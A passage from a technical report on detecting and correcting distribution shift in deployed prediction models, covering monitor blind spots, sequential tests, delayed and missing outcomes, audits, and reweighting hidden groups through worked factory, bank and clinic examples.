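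Suppose the factory in the lubricant example sets an alarm to go off when fewer than 40 or more than 60 machines in a batch of 100 have a high reading. Since half of all machines have one, the alarm goes off for about 3.5% of batches by chance. After the switch to lubricant b, it still goes off for 3.5% of batches. An alarm sensitive enough to go off for half of the batches after the switch would also have gone off for half of the batches before it.

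Sanderink (2026) emphasises in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* that the proof requires the distribution of whole batches to stay the same. If half of the machines still had a high reading but neighbouring machines began to have similar readings, an alarm that compared neighbours could detect the change.

Sanderink uses a more general form of the limit, which also covers small changes in the inputs. For any alarm,

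detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ δ

where δ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of batches. Take the disease that goes from 0.1% to 0.2% of patients. For a single patient, δ is at most 0.1 percentage points, and for a batch of 100 independent patients it is at most 100 times that, or 10 points. An alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate would therefore go off for at most 15% of batches after the disease had doubled.

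### Alarms on scores and confidence

Many monitors track the model's predictions instead of its inputs, for example by comparing this month's risk scores with last month's or by raising an alert when the model becomes less confident. But a fixed model computes its scores from the inputs, so if the distribution of X stays the same, the distribution of the scores does too. The same is true of the disagreement between two models and of anything else a program can calculate from the inputs. The factory's average predicted risk therefore describes only the mix of sensor readings, even though it may look like a running estimate of the failure rate.

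*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more elaborate monitor for prior-fitted networks, which learn from millions of artificial tables and can then make predictions for a new table without further training. The monitor briefly retrains the last part of the network to give different predictions from its original ones on a new batch while staying accurate on some labelled source cases. Doing both is usually easier when the new batch is unfamiliar, so the monitor raises an alarm when accuracy on the labelled cases is unusually high.

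One experiment left the inputs unchanged and permuted the labels, so that every case of one class was relabeled as another. A second experiment changed the proportions of the classes, which is label shift. The table gives results for six of the ten datasets. The AUC here is the chance that the monitor rates a changed batch as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so 0.5 means no detection.

| Dataset | AUC, no change | AUC, labels permuted | Accuracy lost, in points | AUC, class proportions changed |
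|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.51 | 0.51 | 65 | 0.98 |
| Credit Default | 0.57 | 0.56 | 67 | 0.94 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.61 | 0.60 | 83 | 0.57 |
| Waterbirds (images) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 98 | 0.92 |
| Covertype (forest types) | 0.57 | 0.79 | 87 | 1.00 |
| UCI Heart | 0.88 | 0.87 | 52 | 0.76 |

Permuting the labels lowered accuracy by 52 to 98 points, but on nine of the ten datasets the monitor's AUC stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. The exception was Covertype, where the sampling procedure balanced the classes, so changing the labels also slightly changed the inputs. The high baseline for UCI Heart comes from a quirk in the data split. The monitor detected label shift much better, except where the classes have similar inputs, as in Bank Marketing.

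Other experiments gave the same result. Sanderink built an alarm from the errors that a second model predicted for 10,000 small photographs. Its AUC was 0.955 when the photographs were corrupted and exactly 0.500 when only their labels changed. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* reports that an artificial change in P(Y|X) in data on 1.37 million loans left all four of its monitoring measures exactly unchanged. The two null results were inevitable because the experimenters did not change the inputs. They confirm that the monitors work as designed, but they cannot show how often real changes are of this kind.

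Sanderink also gives a less artificial example, a model that ranks up to 100 US stocks by expected return. In 2021 and 2024 its rankings stopped predicting returns, and the usual measures of market volatility gave no useful warning. An alarm based on the predicted errors for individual stocks identified the model's bad days with an AUC of only about 0.55. This is consistent with the limit but does not prove that the inputs stayed the same. With so few stocks, many of which move together, the alarm would be weak even if the inputs had changed.

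In a larger benchmark, *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) ran seven detectors on eleven real data streams. They conclude that such detectors cannot find a change in P(Y|X) unless the inputs also change, but they derive this from the detectors' design, not from the benchmark results. Those results are harder to interpret because only one stream came with a record of when changes occurred. For the other ten, they relied on the performance of a classifier running on the same stream, and one of their measures is known to favour detectors that raise alarms often.

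One recommended detector, D3, trains a classifier to tell recent inputs from older ones and raises an alarm if the classifier succeeds. Oda (2026) found in *What Changed?* that detectors of this type miss every change that affects only P(Y|X).

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Instead of an alarm, some monitors produce an estimate of the model's current accuracy. If f(x) is the class that the model predicts for inputs x, its accuracy in the target is

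accuracy = Σₓ Q(x) Q(Y = f(x) | x)

Q(x) can be estimated from unlabelled inputs, and running the model gives f(x). But estimating Q(Y|X), the distribution of outcomes given inputs, requires outcomes or assumptions about the shift. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without restrictions on the classifier, its accuracy is identifiable only if Q(Y|X) is, meaning that the source data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together leave only one possible Q(Y|X).

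Suppose two different candidates, Q₁(Y|X) and Q₂(Y|X), both fit everything that is known, and a classifier predicts, at each x, the class whose probability under Q₁ exceeds its probability under Q₂ by the most. Because each candidate's class probabilities add up to one, some class is more likely under Q₁ wherever the two differ. The classifier is therefore more accurate under Q₁ than under Q₂, and no method can determine from the available data which accuracy is correct.

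In the factory, both predicted risks are below 50%, so a yes-or-no version of the model predicts that no machine will fail. It is right for 92.1% of machines before the switch and 78.8% after it. Any method that estimates this accuracy from the sensor readings alone must give the same estimate in both periods, so it must be off by at least 6.6 percentage points in one of them.

Even when the inputs do change, they may not indicate what to conclude. Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have flu, and 90% of those with flu have a fever, compared with 10% of the others. A model that diagnoses flu in everyone with a fever is right 90% of the time. Then the share of patients with a fever rises from 18% to 34%. Two explanations fit equally well:

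| | Flu has spread | Another clinic now refers its feverish patients here |
|---|---|---|
| Type of shift | Label shift | Covariate shift |
| What stays the same | Share of flu patients with a fever | Share of feverish patients with flu |
| Patients with flu | 30% | 18% |
| Accuracy of the model | 90% | 82% |

Garg and colleagues use a similar example, with two overlapping bell curves, to show that a method that is right about one type of shift will be wrong about the other. Every method therefore depends on an assumption about the shift, which its users may not notice:

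| How the method estimates accuracy | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Reweights labelled source cases to match the new inputs | P(Y\|X) has not changed, and the source contains every kind of input found in the target |
| Reweights labelled source cases to match the estimated new class proportions | P(X\|Y) has not changed |
| Averages the model's confidence | The model is still calibrated |
| Measures how far the inputs have moved, and predicts the loss of accuracy from earlier labelled shifts | The new shift does as much damage for its size as the earlier ones |
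| Counts the cases above a confidence threshold (average thresholded confidence, or ATC) | The threshold that gave the right accuracy in the source also gives it in the target |

Garg and colleagues' method, ATC, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases above it equals the model's accuracy there. It then estimates accuracy on new inputs as the share above the same threshold. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on a range of image and text datasets, so its assumption is often close to true for such data. This success may not carry over to loans or patients. If Liu and colleagues are right that images and text usually contain most of what determines the label, hidden variables can affect the label less in those datasets.

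### Conformal blindness

*Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) describes a very large change that a well-known statistical test cannot detect. This is the reverse of a harmful hidden change, although it may sound like another one.

The test is a conformal test martingale, and unlike the alarms above, it normally uses outcomes. It scores each new case by how typical it is, such as how likely its outcome was given its inputs. It then ranks the score among those so far and converts the rank into a number between 0 and 1, called a p-value. As long as the order of the cases carries no information, the p-values are spread evenly. The test bets imaginary money against this even spread, starting with 1 unit. If nothing has changed, the chance that the money ever grows to 20 units is at most one in 20, so a large total is evidence of a change.

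In the example, X and Y follow normal distributions with means of 0 and variances of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The best prediction of Y is therefore x/2. Hallberg Szabadváry compares two changes in the means:

| New means of X and Y | New best prediction of Y | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 1 + x/2 | The stake grows beyond 10²⁵⁵ |
| 20 and 10 | 10 + (x − 20)/2 = x/2 | The stake does not grow |

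The second change moves the inputs by 20 standard deviations, so the old and new data form two separate clusters. But P(Y|X) is unchanged, so this is covariate shift. The test misses it because the score depends only on how far Y falls from its prediction, and those errors have not grown. For the same reason, the predictions remain valid and their margins of error are no wider.

In this example the predictions stayed right although P(X) changed, whereas the lubricant predictions became wrong although P(X) stayed the same. Even the simplest monitor of the inputs would have detected the change here. The example assumes that the forecaster knows the true relationship between X and Y everywhere. A model fitted to data near zero might be badly wrong at 20, and its errors would then reveal the change.

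*Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) shows that such blind spots can be harmful. It proves that, for independent cases, a test of this kind misses any change that leaves the distribution of its scores the same. For example, a score based on the size of an error ignores its sign. If outcomes used to fall above and below the predictions equally often, and now always fall above them with errors of the same sizes as before, every prediction is too low but the test will not detect the change.

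The paper demonstrates the problem on a classifier of handwritten digits, using the classifier's confidence as the score. The experiment replaced each digit in a stream of images with a handwritten letter that received almost the same confidence. The classifier can only answer with a digit, so it misclassifies every letter. The test did not distinguish these letters from digits, although it quickly detected letters chosen without regard to confidence.

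Someone who knows how a monitor calculates its score could choose inputs that avoid detection. They would be attacking the monitor, whether or not they also wanted to fool the classifier. Hallberg Szabadváry suggests combining several scores, which would make evasion harder but could leave other blind spots. A score designed for a specific change can detect that change as well as any test could, but its designer has to know in advance what the change will look like.

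The letters look different from digits, so a monitor that examined the images themselves could detect them. Examining the full sensor readings would not help in the factory, because they are the same before and after the shift.

### When a hidden change leaves a trace

The usual reply is that, unlike the change in the lubricant example, most real changes also affect the inputs. When a hidden variable affects both X and Y, like those Reddy and colleagues study, a shift in it can change the inputs too. The inputs of the subprime default model did change.

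Some monitors use such traces successfully. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) introduced one that counts the cases about which a classifier is unsure. The paper reports that it performed about as well as a detector with access to every label, on six datasets with artificial changes and four from cybersecurity. It also raised far fewer false alarms than monitors of the inputs. It works when a change increases or decreases the number of cases near the boundary between two classes.

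Gradual changes can show in the inputs even if the inputs end up where they began. For example, buyers and non-buyers might form two clusters of customers that slowly circle each other until they have traded places. The inputs in the first and last years would look identical, but anyone who followed the clusters from month to month would know that they had swapped. If the swap were sudden, the inputs would not reveal it. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that gradual changes like this can sometimes be detected without labels.

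A trace is much less useful if harmless changes leave traces too. Nguyen and colleagues compared their monitor with 15 others on 14 datasets whose source and target differed in more natural ways. They counted a shift as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, and seven of the shifts did. Three of the standard methods detected most of the harmful shifts at least 95% of the time, but they also raised an alarm at least 90% of the time for most of the harmless ones. On Adult Income, the model was 9 points more accurate on the new data than on the old, and 12 of the 15 methods raised an alarm every time.

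The researchers' own monitor better balanced detecting harmful shifts with ignoring harmless ones. The better of its two versions caught six of the seven harmful shifts at least 99% of the time and stayed silent at least 92% of the time for four of the seven harmless ones. These figures somewhat overstate its performance, because the researchers used examples of the shift to choose a setting for each dataset. With one fixed setting, the monitor stayed silent for 50% of harmless batches and detected 80% of harmful ones. Also requiring a drop in the model's confidence before raising an alarm increased silence on harmless batches to 83% and reduced detection of harmful ones only to 77%. But this requirement would suppress warranted alarms when the model is overconfident.

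### How well visible changes predict hidden ones

A change in the inputs might still be a useful warning if large visible changes tend to come with large hidden ones. The best evidence comes from *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024), which analysed 680 studies from two projects in which research teams at 65 sites repeated the same experiments. Results differed between sites, partly because the participants did. Adjusting for the participants' recorded characteristics often did not remove the differences, so something unrecorded must have varied too. But this remaining shift was usually no stronger than the visible one when both were measured on a suitable standardised scale.

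A random shift model offers an explanation. *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (2026) describes one version, in which many small and unrelated influences make some combinations of X and Y more common and others rarer, at random. Nothing steers these influences towards the inputs or the outcome, so both move. The difference between two sites in the average of any quantity then varies more than chance sampling would explain, by the factor

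(c_s + c_t + Var(W)) / (c_s + c_t)

c_s and c_t are the sampling noise in the source and target, and Var(W) is the strength of the random shift. The factor is the same for every quantity, so one can estimate it from the inputs and apply it to the outcome.

Suppose two hospitals each have records on 1,000 patients, and the averages of many recorded characteristics differ by about three times as much as chance would explain. The factor is then about 9, because it compares variances. For an outcome that affects 10% of patients, chance alone would typically produce a difference of 1.3 percentage points. Under the model, the hospitals should expect a difference of about 4 points.

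Real shifts may also have a systematic part, for example if one hospital specialises in older patients. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) corrects for that part by reweighting and treats the rest as random. According to the paper, reweighting to match every difference in the inputs would mean fitting random fluctuations, and would not remove the additional variation in the outcome.

The hospitals should therefore be less certain about a prediction when their inputs differ a lot, but they cannot tell from the size of the difference whether the prediction is too high or too low. The relationship also depends on the hidden changes being numerous and undirected, which is plausible for differences between research sites. Jin and colleagues limit their claim to natural shifts that nobody designed to cause harm.

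By contrast, a single deliberate decision, such as a regulator redefining default or a supplier switching lubricants, changes one mechanism and leaves everything else the same. An estimate of the hidden shift based on the inputs would then be about zero, and the factory would be confident in its predictions while its failure rate nearly tripled.

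## Detecting and diagnosing the change once outcomes arrive

The factory can detect the change of lubricant from machine failures, though not from sensor readings. If its model is still right, 7.9% of its machines will fail within a year. If 80% of them now run on lubricant b, 21.2% will fail. The factory has to work out which of these rates fits the failures it observes.

### A test that runs outcome by outcome

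The factory can start with the number 1 and, after each outcome, multiply it by the chance of that outcome at the higher rate divided by its chance at the lower rate.

| Outcome | Chance at 7.9% | Chance at 21.2% | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine fails | 0.079 | 0.212 | 2.68 |
| Machine survives | 0.921 | 0.788 | 0.856 |

The running product is called a likelihood ratio. If 17 of the first 80 machines fail, it reaches about 1,050, so these outcomes are about 1,050 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. If only six fail, the ratio is about 0.004.

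Suppose the factory raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1,000. If the model is right and machines fail independently, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most one in 1,000, however long the factory keeps checking. Ordinary significance tests lack this guarantee, and *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) warns that repeating them continuously highly inflates their false-alarm rate.

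To find out how many outcomes the test needs, take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. If the true rate is 21.2%, each outcome adds on average

0.212 × ln(2.68) + 0.788 × ln(0.856) ≈ 0.086

The alarm level is ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9, so the test needs about 80 outcomes, though chance could easily add or subtract 50.

Small changes take much longer to detect. If lubricant b had spread only from 10% to 20% of machines, the true failure rate would be 9.8%. Each outcome would add only 0.0023, even in a test designed for that rate, and the factory would need about 3,000 outcomes to detect the change. The smaller change would also do less damage, causing about 5 extra failures a year per 1,000 machines under the 15% inspection rule, compared with 95 for the larger change.

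### When the new rate is unknown

This calculation assumes the factory knows the new failure rate in advance. The test is a one-sided version of Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, and Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that Wald's test requires known distributions. If the factory tests for 21.2% when the true rate is 9.8%, each outcome lowers the logarithm by 0.044 on average, so the alarm will probably never go off. The same is true for any true rate below about 13.6%.

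One solution is to run ten tests for ten different rates, start each at 0.1 instead of 1, and add up their values. The false-alarm guarantee still holds for the total. The test with the right rate now has to grow 10,000-fold instead of 1,000-fold, which takes about 27 more outcomes for the large change and 1,000 more for the small one.

Podkopaev and Ramdas assume nothing about the distribution of errors except that each error has a known maximum size. Their test calculates an upper limit for the model's average error in the source and a lower limit for its average error since deployment. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The table gives a rough idea of the drawback of making fewer assumptions. Its last row uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that they mention but consider loose, and it covers only a single check against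 a known old rate.

| What the factory assumes | Outcomes needed if the rate rises to 21.2% | If it rises to 9.8% |
|---|---|---|
| It knows the new rate | 80 | 3,000 |
| The new rate is one of ten | 107 | 4,000 |
| Nothing about the new rate (Hoeffding, one check) | 195 | 9,600 |

Continuous checking would add to the last row, while the tighter bounds that Podkopaev and Ramdas use would reduce it.

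A long good record can delay the alarm. After 1,000 outcomes at the old rate, the logarithm of the ratio would typically have fallen to about −66. If the lubricant changed then, the logarithm would need about 840 more outcomes to climb back to the alarm limit. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every outcome and raising an alarm when any of the tests reaches its limit. The factory would again need only about 80 outcomes to detect the change. With this method, false alarms would eventually occur, but on average no more than once every 1,000 outcomes.

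A test of the overall failure rate also misses errors that cancel out. In an earlier variant of the example, the risk rose from 2.8% to 10% at a low reading and fell from 13% to 5.8% at a high one, so the overall rate stayed at 7.9%. A test that calculates its factors separately for each reading could detect the change after about 160 outcomes.

### Outcomes that arrive late

The factory's outcome is whether a machine fails within a year. The factory learns of a failure at once but has to wait the full year to confirm that a machine survived. If it fed outcomes into the test as they came in, the first ones would all be failures, and the test would soon raise a false alarm. A bank that counts defaults on recent loans has the same problem.

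It could wait the full year for each group of machines, or it could test a shorter outcome, such as failure within a month. If failures are spread evenly over the year, the monthly rate rises from about 0.66% to 1.77%. A machine-month carries much less information than a full year, so the test needs about 1,080 of them, but 1,000 machines supply that many in about five weeks.

A bank could track missed payments in the first three months of a loan as an early sign of default. An early outcome is useful only if it still predicts the final one, and a hidden change can also make it a poor predictor. If borrowers began to make their first payments from savings and default later, the early figures would look fine.

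*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates how delayed outcomes affect a detector that relies on them. The model makes 300 predictions a day, and the detector raises an alarm when precision (the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct) falls by more than 5%. With immediate outcomes, the alarm goes off soon after performance starts to decline. A one-week delay postpones the alarm accordingly. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, the alarm never goes off during the simulation, although precision falls from 0.78 to below 0.70 by the end.

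While they wait for outcomes, some companies estimate performance from the model's own probabilities. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), these estimates are typically too optimistic after a concept shift.

### Outcomes that never arrive

A bank learns whether a borrower defaults only if it grants the loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. If accepted applicants become riskier, the bank will eventually find out. But if the applicants it rejects become safer, it will keep rejecting them and never learn that it could have lent to them.

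Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, propose a way to estimate how well a model will perform in a new place when the old data contain outcomes for only some cases. Their method rests on the formula

target error = average over the source of [ Q(x) / P(x) ] × [ D / π(x) ] × error

D is 1 if someone observed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and π(x) is the chance of observing it for a case with inputs x. If the hospital tests one in four patients of a certain kind, each tested patient of that kind counts four times. The ratio Q(x)/P(x) gives more weight to kinds of patients who are more common in the target. The full method also predicts the error from the inputs, which makes the estimate less sensitive to mistakes in the weights.

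Ulichney and Coston tested their method on US intensive-care records. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others with different patients. When they simulated the outcomes, so that they knew the true error, their method had the least bias at all three. They also used real laboratory results, which exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. For one marker of heart trouble, correcting only for the missing results gave a much lower error estimate at two of the hospitals than also correcting for the differences in patients. Without the missing results, nobody can tell which estimate was closer to the true error.

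The method assumes that P(Y|X) is the same in source and target and that, among people with the same inputs, who gets tested is unrelated to the outcome. Ulichney and Coston acknowledge that the available data are not enough to test either assumption directly. In their simulations, every method they tried became increasingly biased when P(Y|X) changed or when a hidden variable affected both the outcome and the chance of observing it.

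The bank example from the start of this report shows why. Brokers checked the income of 750 out of 1,000 applicants with identical inputs. Of those 750, 4% would default, compared with 20% of the 250 whose income was not checked. Suppose an employee phones the brokers and turns down 200 of the unchecked applicants without recording why. The bank lends to the remaining 800, and 40 of them (5%) default. Weighting each borrower by 1,000/800 still gives 5%, but the true rate among all the applicants is 8%.

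### Random audits and their price

If the bank lends to a few randomly chosen applicants regardless of its model's predictions or its employees' judgment, the hidden variable can no longer affect which of these applicants' outcomes the bank observes. These loans also go to current applicants, so the bank does not have to assume that P(Y|X) has stayed the same.

The downside of deciding cases at random depends on the setting. A social network may lose a few minutes of a moderator's time for each post. A bank loses money on bad loans. A court that released randomly chosen defendants could put other people in danger.

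Audits may cost the factory more than they are worth. Suppose it has recalibrated its model after the switch to lubricant b and now inspects every machine with a high reading. Inspections prevent failures, so the factory no longer learns which of these machines would have failed. If the supplier went back to the old mixture, these machines' risk of failure would drop from 34% to 13%, and the unnecessary inspections would cost the factory the equivalent of 10 failures a year.

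To detect this, the factory would have to leave about 60 machines uninspected. While lubricant b remains in use, each of these audits adds 0.34 expected failures and saves an inspection equivalent to 0.15 failures, for a net loss of 0.19. Sixty audits a year would therefore lose the equivalent of about 11 failures, slightly more than the waste they are meant to reveal. The factory would lose less by monitoring the machines with a low reading, which it doesn't inspect anyway. Their failure rate would fall from 8.4% to 2.8%, and about 260 outcomes would be enough to detect the drop. This works only because the lubricant affects both groups.

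Predictions can make audits go further. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to guess the outcomes of unaudited cases. They calculate the monitored model's error from these guesses, then correct it with the audited cases:

estimated error = error on unaudited cases, using guesses + (true error − error using guesses) on audited cases

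The bracketed term corrects any systematic error in the guesses, so the estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor. Zhang and colleagues prove a false-alarm guarantee similar to that of Podkopaev and Ramdas. In their experiments, which included monitoring a language model, the method detected harmful changes sooner than a test using only the true outcomes.

The number of audits this saves depends on how good the guesses are. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) derives the reduction in variance. For a simple average such as the failure rate, the reduction is at most the share of the variation in outcomes that the inputs explain, so guesses can replace fewer audits when hidden variables determine more of the outcome. In the factory after the switch, the sensor readings explain about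 10% of the variation, so guesses based on them could save at most about one audit in ten.

### Splitting a loss of accuracy into its parts

Once outcomes show that a model has become worse, the next step is to find out how much of the loss comes from different inputs and how much from a changed P(Y|X). The method of Cai and colleagues, which the first section mentioned briefly, does this in three steps. Let R_P(x) be the model's average error at inputs x in the source, and R_Q(x) its average error at the same inputs in the target. The two are comparable only where both places have cases, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both:

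S(x) ∝ P(x) Q(x) / (P(x) + Q(x))

They then move from source to target by way of S, changing one thing at a time.

Suppose the factory switches lubricants and a heatwave also pushes 90% of its machines to a high reading. A yes-or-no version of the model predicts that no machine will fail, so its error is the failure rate, which rises from 7.9% to 31.4%. In this case, S gives high readings a weight of 79%.

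| Step | Error before and after the step | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs move from source to shared | 7.9%, 10.9% | 3.0 points |
| P(Y\|X) changes, inputs stay shared | 10.9%, 28.7% | 17.8 points |
| Inputs move from shared to target | 28.7%, 31.4% | 2.7 points |

About three-quarters of the loss comes from the changed P(Y|X). Cai and colleagues suggest a different remedy for each part. If the first part is large, giving more weight to some of the old cases may help. If the second is large, the factory probably needs new outcomes or a new input, such as the lubricant. If the third is large, it needs more data on the kinds of cases that used to be rare. The exact split depends on the choice of S, but Cai and colleagues found that other reasonable choices usually led to similar conclusions.

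The result can narrow the search for the hidden variable, but does not identify it. Liu and colleagues looked for the groups in Puerto Rico whose incomes a model of Californian incomes predicted worst, and found college-educated workers in business and education. These jobs depend on language, and the two places have different official languages. Namkoong, in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, reports that the Californian model did better in Puerto Rico after the researchers added information on language.

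### How common concept shift is

In WhyShift, the study by Liu and colleagues, a changed P(Y|X) was the main cause of about 80% of the large drops in accuracy. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025) expands the study to eight datasets and 172 pairs and again finds this type of shift the most common. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* also finds it the most common, across 7,650 pairs, although its three datasets are the same kind of census data as in WhyShift.

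Like the work of Liu and colleagues, this paper contrasts tables with images, which usually contain most of what determines the label. The contrast is weaker when people change the labelling rule, as RedNote did.

These figures may not apply to a model used in one place for years, because almost all of the WhyShift pairs compare different places. In the one comparison between years that Liu and colleagues highlight, a model of public health insurance trained on data from 2010 lost 6.4 points of accuracy by 2017, and a change in P(Y|X) explained only 13% of the loss. One comparison is not enough to show that concept shift is rare over time, but it is a reason to measure concept shift's share of the loss in each case instead of assuming the 80% figure.

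*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* offers another way to measure both parts, which also works where source and target have no inputs in common. It pairs cases from the source with cases from the target so that the total distance between their inputs is about as small as possible. The average distance within pairs measures covariate shift, and the average difference between their outcomes measures concept shift. The paper proves that

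target error ≤ source error + a × covariate shift + b × concept shift

where a and b depend on how sharply the model and the error measure respond to small changes. The paper applies the method to a competition to predict the heat stability of enzymes. Thousands of entrants had struggled to make predictions for new enzyme families, and the method attributes this mainly to concept shift.

But the method overestimates concept shift when outcomes are partly random, because two machines with the same reading often have different outcomes by chance. If the factory compared two years in which nothing changed, the method would report a concept shift of about 14 percentage points. After the switch to lubricant b, it would report about 24 points, when the true figure is 13. The method is better suited to outcomes that the inputs almost determine. For loans, patients or machine failures, the method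 of Cai and colleagues is easier to interpret.

### Choosing how much recent data to use

If P(Y|X) has changed, the factory can retrain its model on a window of recent outcomes. A short window gives noisy estimates, but a longer one may include outcomes from before the change. When the alarm goes off 80 outcomes after the change, a failure rate estimated from those 80 alone has a typical error of 4.6 percentage points. Adding the 120 outcomes from just before the change halves this noise, but lowers the expected estimate to 13.2%, which is 8 points too low.

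When the failure rate drifts gradually, there is a formula for the best window. If the rate moves by up to Δ in each period and the window covers k periods, the error is roughly

kΔ + 1/√k

The first term is the bias from old data and the second is the noise. According to *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024), the best window is proportional to Δ^(−2/3), and the remaining error to Δ^(1/3). If drift becomes eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long, and the error with that window doubles. Δ is usually unknown, so the paper compares each window with the shorter ones inside it and treats a difference too large to be noise as a sign of bias.

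An experiment in *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) showed the same trade-off after a change. A model with a window of 2,000 cases adapted more slowly than one with a window of 100, but eventually performed better. To address this, the researchers combined models with different windows.

Retraining a model on a fixed schedule can work better than retraining it when an alarm goes off. *When to Retrain* (2026) compared the two in simulations that allowed only a few retrainings. After sudden changes, a fixed schedule gave an accuracy of 70.3%, compared with 61.4% for retraining after a drift alarm and 61.8% for retraining when errors passed a limit. One possible reason is that an alarm goes off when few outcomes from the new regime have arrived, so the retrained model still learns mostly from old ones. When old regimes kept coming back,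 the order reversed, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

### Recalling an old model

When an old regime returns, retraining makes no use of what the model learned about it before. Widmer and Kubat addressed this in 1996 with a family of programs that learn from a window of recent examples and also store descriptions of what they learned in earlier periods. The programs constantly monitor their performance, use it to adjust the window, and reuse a stored description when its regime seems to have returned. An earlier version without this memory needed as many examples to learn a regime on its thousandth appearance as on its first.

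Choosing between stored models can take far fewer outcomes than estimating a new failure rate. Suppose the factory's supplier alternates between the two mixtures of lubricants and the factory has kept a model for each. The factory then knows both failure rates, as the simplest sequential test requires, and about 35 outcomes are enough to favour the right model by 20 to 1. Estimating the new rate from scratch with a typical error of 2 percentage points would take more than 400 outcomes.

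Recalling a stored model fails if the regime is new, and it can also pick the wrong model. In the version of the example with exchanged failure rates, 21.2% of machines fail after the switch, the same share as with the original rates, but machines with low readings are now the ones more likely to fail. A factory that had stored models for both situations could not use the overall failure rate to choose between them. If it compared failures at each reading, about 16 outcomes would usually be enough.

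*Recall or Relearn?* (2026) proposes a way to reuse old data while limiting the harm from a bad choice. It is designed for models that predict directly from a set of labelled examples, so it stores old examples instead of trained models. One part of the system selects stored sets that have recently given accurate predictions. Another compares the system's error with that from using a window of the latest examples, and keeps the accumulated excess within a fixed bound, with older errors counting for less. The system can therefore try an old regime's examples at little risk, but when the regime is new it still has to wait for outcomes.

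## Estimating the hidden variable from proxies

If the factory recorded which lubricant each machine uses, it would not have to wait for failures. With the lubricant as an input, the model would predict 2% or 10% for a machine using lubricant a and 10% or 40% for one using lubricant b, depending on the reading. Those predictions would stay correct whatever mixture the supplier delivered. Recording the variable is the simplest remedy for a hidden change and is worth considering before the methods below.

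Observing the hidden variable isn't always possible. Brokers who skip income checks are unlikely to report it. Sometimes an organisation has the variable in its training data but not in later data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give the example of sensitive demographic categories. In the factory, an engineer might have tested the lubricant in every machine during the training year, with no tests since.

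### Reweighting the hidden groups

In that case the factory knows each lubricant's failure rates and lacks only the new mixture. If behaviour within each group has not changed, the correct prediction in the target is

Q(Y | x) = Σᵤ P(Y | x, u) Q(u | x)

As in the bank example, Bayes' rule makes each group's new share at x proportional to P(u | x) Q(u) / P(u). Putting this into the equation gives the adjustment formula of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues:

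Q(Y | x) ∝ Σᵤ P(Y | x, u) P(u | x) Q(u) / P(u)

Each group's prediction counts in proportion to the group's old share at x times a weight, which is the group's new overall share divided by its old one. When lubricant b goes from 10% of machines to 80%, its weight is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, and the weight of a is 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22. At a high reading, the formula gives 0.40 × 0.1 × 8 + 0.10 × 0.9 × 0.22 = 0.34, which is the true risk. The factory doesn't need to retrain anything. If the mixture changes again, it only has to replace the weights.

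### Finding the weights without outcomes

The weights depend on Q(u), which the factory has not observed. Unlabelled inputs can reveal it if the groups have different inputs. For any yes-or-no feature f of the inputs,

Q(f) = Σᵤ P(f | u) Q(u)

Suppose machines on b ran hotter, with 90% of them having a high reading compared with 50% of those on a. The overall share of high readings would then be 50% plus 0.4 times the share of machines on b. If it rose from 54% to 82%, b's share must have risen from 10% to 80%. With more groups, the factory would need more features. Each feature would give one equation, and the factory would solve the equations together as a linear system. A common choice is to train a classifier and use its predictions as the features.

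In the actual example, half of the machines using each lubricant have a high reading. The equation becomes 0.5 = 0.5 Q(a) + 0.5 Q(b), which is true for every mixture of lubricants. The factory can therefore learn nothing about the lubricant from unlabelled readings, however many it collects.

The standard corrections fail here too. A covariate-shift correction gives more weight to readings that have become more common, but none have, so the predictions stay at 2.8% and 13%. A label-shift correction estimates the new failure rate from changes in the inputs, and because the inputs haven't changed, the estimate stays at 7.9%. Even with the true rate of 21.2%, the correction would only multiply the odds of failure by the same factor at both readings. Like the factory's earlier attempt to recalibrate its model, this nearly restores the correct risks with the original failure rates but not with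 the exchanged ones.

### An invoice code as a proxy

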